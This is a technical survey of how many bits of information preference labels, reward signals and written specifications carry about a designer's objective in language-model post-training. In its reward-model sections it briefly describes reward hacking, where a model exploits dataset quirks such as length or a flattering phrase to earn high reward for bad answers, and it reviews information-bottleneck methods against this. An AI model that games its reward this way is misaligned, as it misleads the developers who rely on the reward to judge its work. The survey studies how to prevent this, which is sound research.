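# Measuring the Information Content of Alignment Feedback and Specifications

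## What is being measured, and the measures of information used

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, a phase called pretraining. In the next phase, post-training, they try to turn the predictor into an assistant that behaves as they intend, an aim researchers call alignment. They use preference labels, which record which of two responses a judge preferred; reward signals, which score the model's attempts at a task; and specifications, which are documents about how a model should behave, some of which are called constitutions. All of these stand in for the objective, which is what the designer wants the model to pursue or respect. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how much information about the objective reaches the model. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the amount of information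 in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a standard formal distinction between an objective and its stand-in. The designer's real preferences are a function r\* that gives every outcome a score. The AI never has r\*, so it optimises an approximation, r̂, which it builds from whatever the designer sends.

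### How labels, rewards and documents enter training

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons. For each one, a judge, often a paid annotator and sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes answer scales with five or eight steps, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Early work at Anthropic collected answers on eight steps but kept only the winner for training. An eight-step answer can hold up to three bits, while the binary record holds at most one. The label is also purely relative, so if both responses are wrong, it records only which one the judge found less bad.

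In the classic method, developers use these labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The model can then score responses that no judge has read.

Those scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Either way, the model gets little feedback from each attempt. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, where every token contributes to the error that training reduces, with reinforcement learning, where the model receives a single number, often just success or failure,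 at the end of a long attempt.

A specification is prose, and developers have to convert it into something a model can train on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's document as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for human readers. When Anthropic announced a new constitution in January 2026, it described Claude as the primary reader. Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material: documents about the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such procedure in *Teaching Claude Why*. They split the constitution into sections, generate situations in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem, and have Claude draft a reply. Claude then rereads the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrites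 the reply to fit that section better. The researchers train the model on the finished exchanges.

The channels therefore overlap. When Claude ranks two responses using the constitution, it produces a preference label, and a reward model trained on such labels produces a reward signal. Adding up the bits in the constitution, the labels and the reward signal would count the same intention three times.

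### Bits sent, bits about the objective, bits needed

Suppose that a designer has one rule in mind out of a list of eight, and that an observer who has the list considers all eight equally likely. Three yes/no questions settle the matter, since each can halve the list. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, gives the same answer:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The entropy of X is the average number of bits that an observer gains by learning the value of X. If X is one of eight equally likely rules, its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the observer already gave one rule an even chance and spread the rest equally over the other seven, the entropy would be about 2.4 bits, because the observer would have less left to learn. Entropy is also closely related to message length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) show in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the best code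 for messages from a known source has an average length within one bit of the source's entropy.

When the designer sends feedback, we can ask how many bits were sent, how many of those are about the rule, and how many would have been enough. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ greatly.

The number of bits sent, or raw bits, is the length of the message after the best possible compression, whatever the message is about. Suppose a judge is asked ten times whether the rule is among the first four on the list. If the judge never errs, the ten answers are identical and compress to a single bit. Random errors increase the number of raw bits but make the answers less useful.

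| Chance that each answer is wrong | Raw bits in ten answers | Bits about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 5.7 | just under 1 |
| 40% | 9.96 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |

The dataset with the most raw bits comes from a judge who tosses a coin. The designer could raise the last column above 1 bit by asking different questions, but never above 3 bits, because a choice among eight equally likely rules contains at most 3 bits of information.

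The same gap is larger in written instructions. The sentence "Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty." has 42 characters and takes up 336 bits in ASCII, a common code that uses eight bits per character. An observer who learns from it which of the eight rules the designer chose gains 3 bits of information. The other 333 bits encode spelling, grammar and a choice of wording that could have been different without changing the rule.

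Mutual information makes "bits about the rule" exact:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the observer knows Y, so mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty. Ten answers from the judge with a 10% error rate reduce the observer's uncertainty from 3 bits to slightly more than 2. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a particular observation can leave someone less certain than before, as when an observer who was nearly sure of one rule sees a label that counts against it, but the average reduction over all possible observations is never negative. A figure such as "half a bit per label" therefore describes a way of collecting labels and need not hold for any particular label.

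A related measure compares two probability distributions, P and Q. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. If an observer who considers eight rules equally likely learns that the designer's rule is among the first four, the probability of each of those four rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the divergence of the new beliefs (P) from the old (Q) is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Learning the exact rule would give a divergence of 3 bits. The average divergence over every message the designer might have sent equals the mutual information between the message and the rule. The order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in this example makes the divergence infinite, because a code designed for only four rules has no codewords for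 the other four.

KL divergence has a second, separate use in alignment. Developers often keep a model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, and Marklund and colleagues represent this by subtracting from the expected reward a KL divergence between the new behaviour and a default. Here it measures how far behaviour has moved, and a model can move a long way in a direction unrelated to the objective.

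The number of bits needed depends on what the designer would accept. Identifying the rule with certainty takes 3 bits. If any rule from the correct half of the list would do, 1 bit is enough. If the AI has to name the exact rule but may be wrong a quarter of the time, the feedback must carry at least 1.49 bits about the rule. This bound follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to remaining uncertainty.

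OpenAI considers an informal version of this question when it asks whether a capable model could work from a goal as short as "be helpful and safe". It answers that intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values. The example supports this within limits, since even a very intelligent observer cannot deduce which of eight equally likely rules the designer picked, and the missing bits have to come from the designer. But the rules are equally likely only by assumption, and a model that has read a lot of human writing may have good reason to favour some of them before it receives any feedback.

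### What processing cannot add

Between the designer's wishes and the finished model there are many steps, and one theorem covers all of them. The data processing inequality holds for every function T that someone might apply to a message Y from a source X:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y))

Processing a message cannot add information about its source, and random processing cannot add any on average. If ten noisy labels carry a quarter of a bit about the rule, a reward model that learns only from those labels carries at most a quarter of a bit about it, as does anything trained only against that reward model. Marklund and colleagues use this data processing inequality to relate the number of bits sent to the amount of information about the objective. When the designer sends a message of fixed length k bits and the AI builds r̂ only from that message, k must be at least I(r\*; r̂). If the length can vary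 with the objective, the average length may fall below the mutual information, but only by a logarithmic amount.

The condition "from that message only" is hard for a language model to meet, because people whose wishes resemble the designer's wrote much of its pretraining text, and that text also carries information about the objective. A label that carries little information may then seem to teach the model more than it does, when the model already knew most of the rule. Counting this knowledge as part of the starting point corrects the error, and it puts H(X) below 3 before the first label arrives. Synthetic data needs the same correction, because a million rankings that a model produces from a constitution carry no more information about the designer's intention than the constitution and the model's earlier knowledge did together.

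There can still be good reason to produce them, because the inequality limits the amount of information but not how much easier it becomes to learn in another form. Thousands of worked conversations may teach a model what it failed to learn from the document, even though they add no information about the objective.

### The length of the shortest program

Entropy belongs to a source of messages, and someone has to supply the probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the limitation with a source that can emit only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the two messages are. Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s, applies to an individual object x and uses no probabilities:

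K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print the string and stop. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length. If a short program can compute a source's probabilities, the expected complexity of the source's messages is close to its Shannon entropy. Neither measure separates meaningful information from noise.

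Conditional complexity allows the program to use something given, y:

K(x|y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as input. Without any input, a program that prints a 42-character sentence stating one of eight rules may need a few hundred bits. If the input is a file with one sentence for each rule, the program needs only the sentence's position in the file, which takes 3 bits, plus a small fixed overhead. In studies of AI training, y is usually the pretrained model that interprets the feedback, so the result depends on what that model has already learned.

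This definition is hard to turn into a measurement for two reasons. The first is that K depends on the choice of computer or programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between them, a constant that does not grow with x. This constant is negligible for long strings but much larger than the information in a 3-bit rule. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) therefore warn in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that assigning one number to the complexity of one string means very little.

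No program can compute a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Cosma Shalizi relays a short proof in the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). If such a program existed, one could use it to build a program V that goes through all strings in order, stops at the first whose complexity exceeds V's own length, and prints it. V would then be a shorter description of that string than its shortest description, which is a contradiction.

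Researchers can find a short program or message that produces the result and report its description length. This gives an upper bound on the complexity K, but opinions differ on how close such bounds are. Grünwald and Vitányi hold that for many ordinary compressors, compressed size comes close to K for most strings of interest. Shalizi denies that the file compressor gzip can approximate K at all. The disagreement is mostly about whether approximation means coming close for typical strings from a favourable set or guaranteeing closeness for every string. Alignment data comes with no such guarantee, so the safe reading of a compression result is that the complexity is at most the reported number of bits.

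### What each kind of study can reveal

A calculation gives an upper bound on the amount of information. Ten yes/no answers hold at most ten bits, whatever the question was. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses similar reasoning when it compares the gigabit or megabit of training data in a typical post-training run with a terabit of model weights. Such figures are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they don't show whether any of the bits concern the objective.

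A theorem can establish a lower bound, as Fano's inequality does with 1.49 bits. This bound applies to every possible method of sending feedback, including those not yet invented. However, it depends on its assumptions, and the figure changes if one of the eight rules is more likely than the others.

Experiments can measure how much feedback a particular model needs under a particular training method. A researcher could give an AI one label, then two, then four, and note when it begins to act on the designer's rule. The result depends on the model's prior knowledge and how efficiently it learns, as well as on the information in the labels. When extra labels stop helping, they may be redundant, or the test may be too coarse to detect what they added.

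Compression studies start with the trained model and look for the smallest change that makes the untrained version behave the same way. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the size of this change as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance on a task, not counting the pretrained model the program can use. The measure concerns behaviour on the chosen task. A very short program may be enough because the objective is simple, or because the model already learned the behaviour in pretraining and the program only has to select it.

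Researchers use conceptual arguments to examine what the other studies take for granted. The eight-rule example works because someone wrote the list and gave each entry a probability of 1/8. Nobody has a comparable list of what people might want from an AI system, and dividing up the possibilities differently would change the number of bits. Collecting more labels or building better compressors cannot show whether there is a correct way to divide them.

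## Calculating how many bits a set of preference labels can carry

A two-way preference label holds at most one bit, so even a large set of labels contains little information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released human judgements on 40,476 pairs of responses. A list of the winners would fit in about five kilobytes, or two pages of text. The prompts and responses take up far more space, but only the labels record the annotators' opinions. The annotators chose among six options rather than two, which raises the limit to 2.6 bits per judgement.

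Most labels carry much less than that about the objective. If O is the objective, X a prompt with its two responses, and Y the label, then

I(O;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|O,X)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the label before seeing it. The second is the judge's noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the objective exactly. A label is informative only if the learner could not have predicted it but someone who knew the objective could have.

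The first term, the entropy of the labels, falls below one bit whenever one answer is more common than the other. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters check work against factual criteria, and about 70% of the checks pass. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so even a perfect rater supplies at most that much per verdict. Noise reduces this very little, because the criteria concern things like computed values and required fields, and human raters agree on 99.8% of verdicts.

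The order in which an annotator sees two responses is arbitrary, so neither position should win more often. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. Binary preference labels fall short of one bit each mostly because of noise and annotator habits that a learner can pick up quickly. If longer responses win 70% of the time and the learner knows this, each label can carry at most 0.88 bits.

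### What an agreement rate implies

Noise in preference labels is hard to measure because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Researchers usually report how often judges agree, and converting that rate into bits takes further assumptions. Suppose two judges agree on 75% of pairs.

One reading treats 75% as the accuracy of a label. Each label then carries 1 − H(0.75) = 0.19 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. This is correct if one of the judges never errs, since the other judge's agreement rate is then an accuracy. Usually both judges are fallible, and they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability a, independently of the other and equally often on every pair, then

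a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

The solution is a = 0.854, so a label is right about 85% of the time and carries 1 − H(0.854) = 0.40 bits, about twice the first figure calculated from the same observation.

Real pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose every judge identifies the better response in half of the pairs and guesses at random in the other half, even though one response is still better. Two judges again agree 75% of the time. If a learner can tell which pairs are easy, it gets one bit from each easy pair and nothing from the hard ones, an average of 0.50 bits per label. Otherwise, it can only treat every label as 75% likely to be right, and it gets 0.19 bits per label.

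*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of assumption matters. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. That is correct if the experts disagreed only on pairs where they were guessing, since a model can only guess there too. But if each expert errs independently on 17% of all pairs, a majority vote of three is right 92% of the time, and a perfect model would match it that often. The best model in the paper reached 65.7%, about 6 percentage points below the first bound and 26 below the second.

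Three votes per pair cannot distinguish uniform, independent errors from a mixture of clear pairs and coin tosses, because the share of unanimous pairs follows arithmetically from the pairwise agreement rate. A fourth vote would help, since in the 75% example four judges would split two against two on 9% of pairs with uniform, independent errors and on 19% with the mixture.

Neither test detects errors that the judges share. Two judges who always pick the longer response agree perfectly, but their labels reveal only a preference for length. Shared errors are a particular worry when the judges are language models. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may be more accurate, or similar training may have given them the same biases. Models and humans agreed about 80% to 90% of the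 time, so the models are unlikely to share only arbitrary errors, but humans and models can share a bias too.

Asking the same person twice measures only a different kind of noise, the part that changes from day to day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated some judgements three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Stable biases don't lower this figure because they affect both judgements in the same way.

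The table converts several recent rates into bits, assuming that every comparison has two equally common answers. This assumption is only roughly true of some of the studies.

| Who agreed | Agreement | Bits per label if the rate is an accuracy | Bits per label if errors are independent and uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
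| Experts comparing research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| The worked example | 75% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Human annotators (*TaP*) | about 80% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Language models (*TaP*) | over 90% | over 0.53 | over 0.70 |

Comparisons of professional work give similar numbers but take much more time. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared deliverables from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so under the independent-error assumption the verdicts supplied at most about a third of a bit per hour of expert labour. The experts also wrote detailed justifications, which could carry much more information.

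Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreement first. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining annotations have a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89, but a new annotator would agree with them less closely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and finds diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs.

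Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than noise. If half the annotators want brief answers and the other half want detail, two annotators picked at random may agree no more often than chance, and the formulas above give zero bits. Each label may still carry a full bit about what its own annotator wants if the dataset records who gave it, but pooling the labels discards that information.

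Collecting several votes on one pair also has a drawback, because the votes carry less information than the same number of labels on different pairs. Three independent labels on different pairs, each 85% accurate, carry 1.20 bits in total. On the same pair, they carry 0.75 bits about which response is better, or 0.68 if the dataset keeps only the majority choice and not the vote count.

### How much better, as well as which

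In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. If errors are independent, a strong preference carries 0.38 bits and a slight one 0.13. The samples are small (46 and 29 comparisons), but the difference suggests that reducing graded answers to a winner before training, a practice Lambert describes, discards information about which labels are more reliable.

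Noise can make preference labels more informative. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that noise-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Whether getting B for certain is better than an even gamble between A and C depends on the sizes of the gaps, but comparing the three with each other reveals only their order, no matter how often the comparisons are repeated. Noisy answers can also reveal the gaps, because people waver most between options of similar value, so the gap affects how often they choose each option. However, the learner must know how gaps translate into error rates. The paper shows that without that knowledge, the best policy can again remain undetermined. The figures in the table therefore cover information about which response is better, not what repeated noisy answers reveal about how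 much better it is.

### Why later labels add less

A label also gives less information to a learner that already has a good guess. If a learner is already 90% sure which response is better, it expects the label from the judge who is right 85% of the time to match its guess 78% of the time. That leaves it with 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the label. The judge's noise accounts for 0.61 of those bits, so the label carries only 0.15 bits about the right answer, down from 0.39. A pretrained model starts with many such guesses, and each label improves its guesses about later labels.

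Statisticians have a formula for the decline. Suppose the objective comes down to k adjustable quantities, such as the weights a judge gives to accuracy, brevity and politeness. After n labels, the typical error in each estimate is proportional to 1/√n. Four times as many labels halve the error, and halving the error is worth one bit per quantity. The information that the labels give about all k quantities, written θ, therefore grows roughly as

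I(θ;Y₁,…,Yₙ) ≈ (k/2) log₂ n + constant

Each doubling of the dataset adds about k/2 bits. With k = 100, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels adds about 50 bits, or 0.005 bits per new label. The next 50 bits require another 20,000 labels.

This is compatible with the figure of 0.40 bits per label, which measures how much a label reveals about its own pair to someone who has no idea which response is better. A learner that has already trained on 10,000 labels can predict most new ones, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly the judge's noise. Noisier labels lower the formula's constant but leave its slope unchanged, so halving the statistical weight of every label reduces the total by about k/2 bits, the same as losing half the dataset.

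The formula holds for "regular" models, in which the data determine every parameter and there are many more labels than parameters. Large neural networks are not regular. For a reward model with seven billion parameters and 20,000 labels, the formula would give about 50 billion bits, although the labels contain at most 20,000. Many settings of a network's parameters also produce the same predictions, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that in such models the coefficient of log n can be well below k/2. So k has to be an effective number of parameters, and nobody knows what that number is for human preferences.

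The formula's other assumptions can fail too. If the objective is one of eight rules, the labels can carry at most three bits about it. If new topics keep bringing in new considerations, k grows with the dataset and the returns diminish more slowly. The formula also assumes that the questions are chosen without regard to what the learner already knows. A learner that chooses its own questions can do much better, as in twenty questions, where each answer halves the possibilities. Wang and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that consults the judge only when the reward functions still consistent with the data score an attempt differently. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs depends on the complexity of the reward function and the precision required, not on how many attempts the AI makes in training.

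### Estimating information from real labels

Researchers can also estimate how much information the labels carry without knowing the noise rate or k. One method, sequential coding, trains a model on the labels so far and has it predict the next batch. A label to which the model gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. The method then adds the batch to the training data and repeats. The total is the length of a message from which a receiver with the same texts, pretrained model and training procedure could reconstruct every label. It is therefore an upper limit, apart from a small overhead, on the labels' conditional complexity.

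An invented run with 8,000 labels might look like this:

| Labels | Average surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.85 | 1,700 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 0.82 | 3,280 |
| All | 0.86 | 6,880 |

Suppose the final model has an average surprise of 0.80 bits per label on fresh labels. Encoding all 8,000 labels with that model would take 6,400 bits, which is 480 fewer than it took while the model was still learning the pattern. For an ideal learner with correct assumptions, the expected excess over the bits due to the judge's noise alone equals the mutual information between the labels and the objective. Real learners can overestimate this quantity by learning slowly, or underestimate it by never finding the pattern and treating it as noise. The calculation also can't show whether the pattern is the objective or a preference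 for long answers.

Usable information is the other method. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a limited family of models, V:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve, without access to X in the first term and with it in the second. An encrypted message contains all the Shannon information of the original but no usable information for a model that can't break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to this measure. Turning a constitution into worked conversations can also create usable information.

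Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta turned this into a practical test in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022). They trained one model on the real inputs and another on blank ones, then measured how much lower the first model's log loss was on held-out labels. A small difference means the dataset is hard for that family of models. The same comparison gives each example a score, and they found that examples with very low scores were often mislabelled.

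Accuracy alone gives a rough minimum for the usable information in preference labels. The 65.7% that Lv and colleagues reached corresponds to at least 0.07 bits per label if both answers are equally common. GPT-5, asked directly which report was better, matched 59.9% of the labels, which corresponds to about 0.03 bits. These numbers measure how well the text predicts the label, not how much the label reveals about the objective. A dataset in which the longer response always wins would score a full bit per label, even if length had little to do with the objective.

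Training a reward model also produces an estimate of this kind. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that minimising the usual training loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between text and label. With balanced labels, the bound is one bit minus the loss in bits. Training software normally reports loss in natural-logarithm units. A loss of 0.55 in those units on held-out data is 0.79 bits, so the text must carry at least 0.21 bits about each label.

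### Keeping only the information that predicts preferences

A reward model trained this way will use any feature of the text that helps it predict labels, including accidents of the dataset. The AI can later exploit those accidents to earn high rewards for bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to prevent this with an information bottleneck, which forces the network to squeeze each text into a small, noisy summary S before scoring it. The training goal is to maximise

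I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

The first term favours summaries that predict the label. The second penalises everything else that the summary retains about the text, and β sets their relative weight. Computing either term exactly is impractical for long texts, so the method optimises bounds. The network converts each response into a mean and a spread for each of up to 128 numbers, samples those numbers, and passes them to a second, small network that outputs the reward. The ordinary ranking loss replaces the first term, and the KL divergence between the summary's distribution and a normal distribution shared by all responses replaces the second. The summary keeps a feature only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the increase in divergence, weighted by β.

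In one experiment, the researchers used a larger reward model to simulate the human judge and flipped 25% of its labels. Because they set the error rate themselves, the first reading of 75% applies, and each label carried about 0.19 bits. When they trained an AI against a standard reward model, the reward from that model kept rising while the simulated human's score fell, whereas both scores rose with InfoRM.

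With real preference data, InfoRM predicted held-out labels from the same source about as accurately as a standard reward model (73.7% against 73.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness data). On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InfoRM was 46.9% accurate and the standard model 40.6%. AIs trained against InfoRM also wrote shorter responses. These results are what one would expect if the discarded information was of little use for predicting preferences, though the largest models tested had only seven billion parameters.

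A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, covers four models and fifteen datasets. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had summaries far from those of ordinary responses, so the researchers added a penalty for that distance. The bottleneck alone did not always beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

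The method has a deeper limit, because it treats information as relevant if it helps predict the labels. If judges consistently favour long answers, length predicts the label, so the bottleneck tends to keep it. Li and colleagues similarly object that general compression cannot guarantee that any particular bias is removed. Their method requires the designer to name the bias, then penalises information about it in the reward model's internal state.

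They tested this by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in 80% of the training pairs, usually the preferred one. They then added it to the worse response in the test pairs. A standard reward model still chose correctly 79.7% of the time, InfoRM 84.0%, and their method 86.2%. InfoRM's general compression thus removed much of the bias without anyone naming it. The gain on length was modest, with the correlation between length and reward falling from 0.53 to 0.47. A designer who names length or flattery as irrelevant also adds information about the objective that the labels did not contain, and a count of bits per label omits this information.

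## Calculating how many bits a reward signal supplies

When a program marks a maths answer right or wrong, its verdict holds at most one bit, the same limit as for a two-way preference label, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to reach the answer. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines base a calculation on how this differs from supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given text. Supervised learning offers information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the usual kind of reinforcement learning offers a roughly constant amount per attempt, however long the attempt is.

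For supervised learning, the information in the data can be measured by adding up the surprisal of each token (its negative log probability under the model) during the first pass through the data, much as sequential coding does for preference labels. Language-model datasets usually contain about one bit per token, so memorising a 5,000-token worked solution requires up to about 5,000 bits. A pass/fail verdict on an attempt of the same length supplies at most one bit.

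### Why the length of the attempt drops out

The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which make a model's successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely. After an attempt with text τ, the method changes the weights in proportion to

G = A · ∇ log π(τ)

Here π(τ) is the probability the model gave to its own text, and ∇ log π(τ) is a list with one number per weight, which specifies how to change the weights to make that text more likely. The advantage, A, is a single number equal to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for several attempts at the same problem.

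Someone who has the model and the text of the attempt, but not the reward, can already compute the whole list. Only A is missing. By the data processing inequality,

I(G;R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ m

where R is the unknown reward function, the history is everything that happened earlier in training, and m is the number of values that A can take. Neither the length of the attempt nor the size of the model appears in the bound. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs of several such limits, applies the same reasoning to the objection that an update to a large model has billions of entries. Multiplying a long list by one number adds no information about the task beyond that number.

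The proof assumes that the text of the attempt does not depend on the unknown reward function. This holds when a model works through a maths problem alone. It can fail when an agent reads error messages or talks to a user, because what it reads may reveal what the task requires before any score arrives. Thinking Machines also restricts the claim to policy gradients, since a method that trains the model to predict its environment could extract more information from each attempt.

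Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, credits Yingru Li with a similar formula, a limit of log₂ B bits per attempt, where B is the batch size (the number of attempts per update). Thinking Machines also writes log B, but its B is the number of bins for rounding the advantage, written as m above.

Subtracting a group's average makes the number of possible advantages depend on the group's size. With 16 pass/fail attempts at one problem, an advantage can take 31 values, which would allow almost 5 bits. But those values partly encode how the other 15 attempts went, so counting 5 bits for each attempt would count the same verdicts several times. All 16 verdicts together hold at most 16 bits. The batch-size formula also fails for a batch of one, because it gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while a single verdict can carry a full bit if the baseline is a fixed number.

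### Counting a whole training run

Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

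Even these totals may be too high. *sft v rl* considers problems with exactly one right answer. Two attempts with the same answer must get the same verdict, so the second verdict is redundant. If K attempts produce M different answers, either one of the M is right or none is, so there are M + 1 possible patterns of verdicts, and the verdicts carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits about the right answer. With 32 attempts, M is at most 32, so the limit is 5.04 bits per problem, and the total for 10,000 such problems falls from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The higher figure treats each problem's 32 verdicts as separate coin tosses, as they might seem to someone who had not seen the answers.

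If the reward supplies so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 1 are a single column and a single row. Rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have about three million parameters in total, compared with the model's eight billion. After reinforcement learning on MATH and on a set of grade-school problems, they reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. On a larger and harder dataset, with another model, the training curves were almost identical at every rank.

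In supervised learning, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This is what one would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity.

The reinforcement learning result fits the calculation but does not test it closely. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store two bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about six million bits, nearly 20 times the calculated maximum, so it would have had enough room even if every attempt had supplied ten bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides a much tighter test. It reports getting most of the gain on the grade-school problems by training only 13 parameters.

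### How the pass rate changes the count

Like a preference label, a verdict carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, its pass rate, the average is the entropy

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds the pass rate p that maximizes the entropy of a pass/fail reward by taking the derivative, log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = 0.5. In a group of eight attempts, four successes correspond to 1 bit per attempt, two to 0.81 bits and one to 0.54.

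Supervised learning, by contrast, supplies more bits when the model is weak. A model that assigned probability p to a correct answer gains log₂(1/p) bits from seeing it, so a lower p means more bits.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
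| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The first row describes an untrained model that has to guess one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the correct token supplies about 92,000 times as many bits as being told whether a guess is right. Most of the difference comes from having to search for the token. The model would need about 100,000 guesses to find it, and 16.6 bits spread over 100,000 guesses is 0.00017 bits per guess, nearly all of the 0.00018 in the table. As *sft v rl* points out, a correct example is rich in information only if someone else has already done the work of finding it.

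In the last row, the figure for the verdict is higher than the figure for the answer because the two columns measure different things. The 0.15 bits are what the model gains from seeing the answer when its favourite turns out to be right, while the 0.47 bits are the average gain from a verdict, including the 10% of cases in which the attempt fails. A fair comparison averages both, and a verdict then cannot supply more than the answer, since anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. For example, if a model gives three possible answers accurate probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, seeing the answer supplies 1.30 bits on average, and a verdict on one guess drawn from the same probabilities supplies 0.89.

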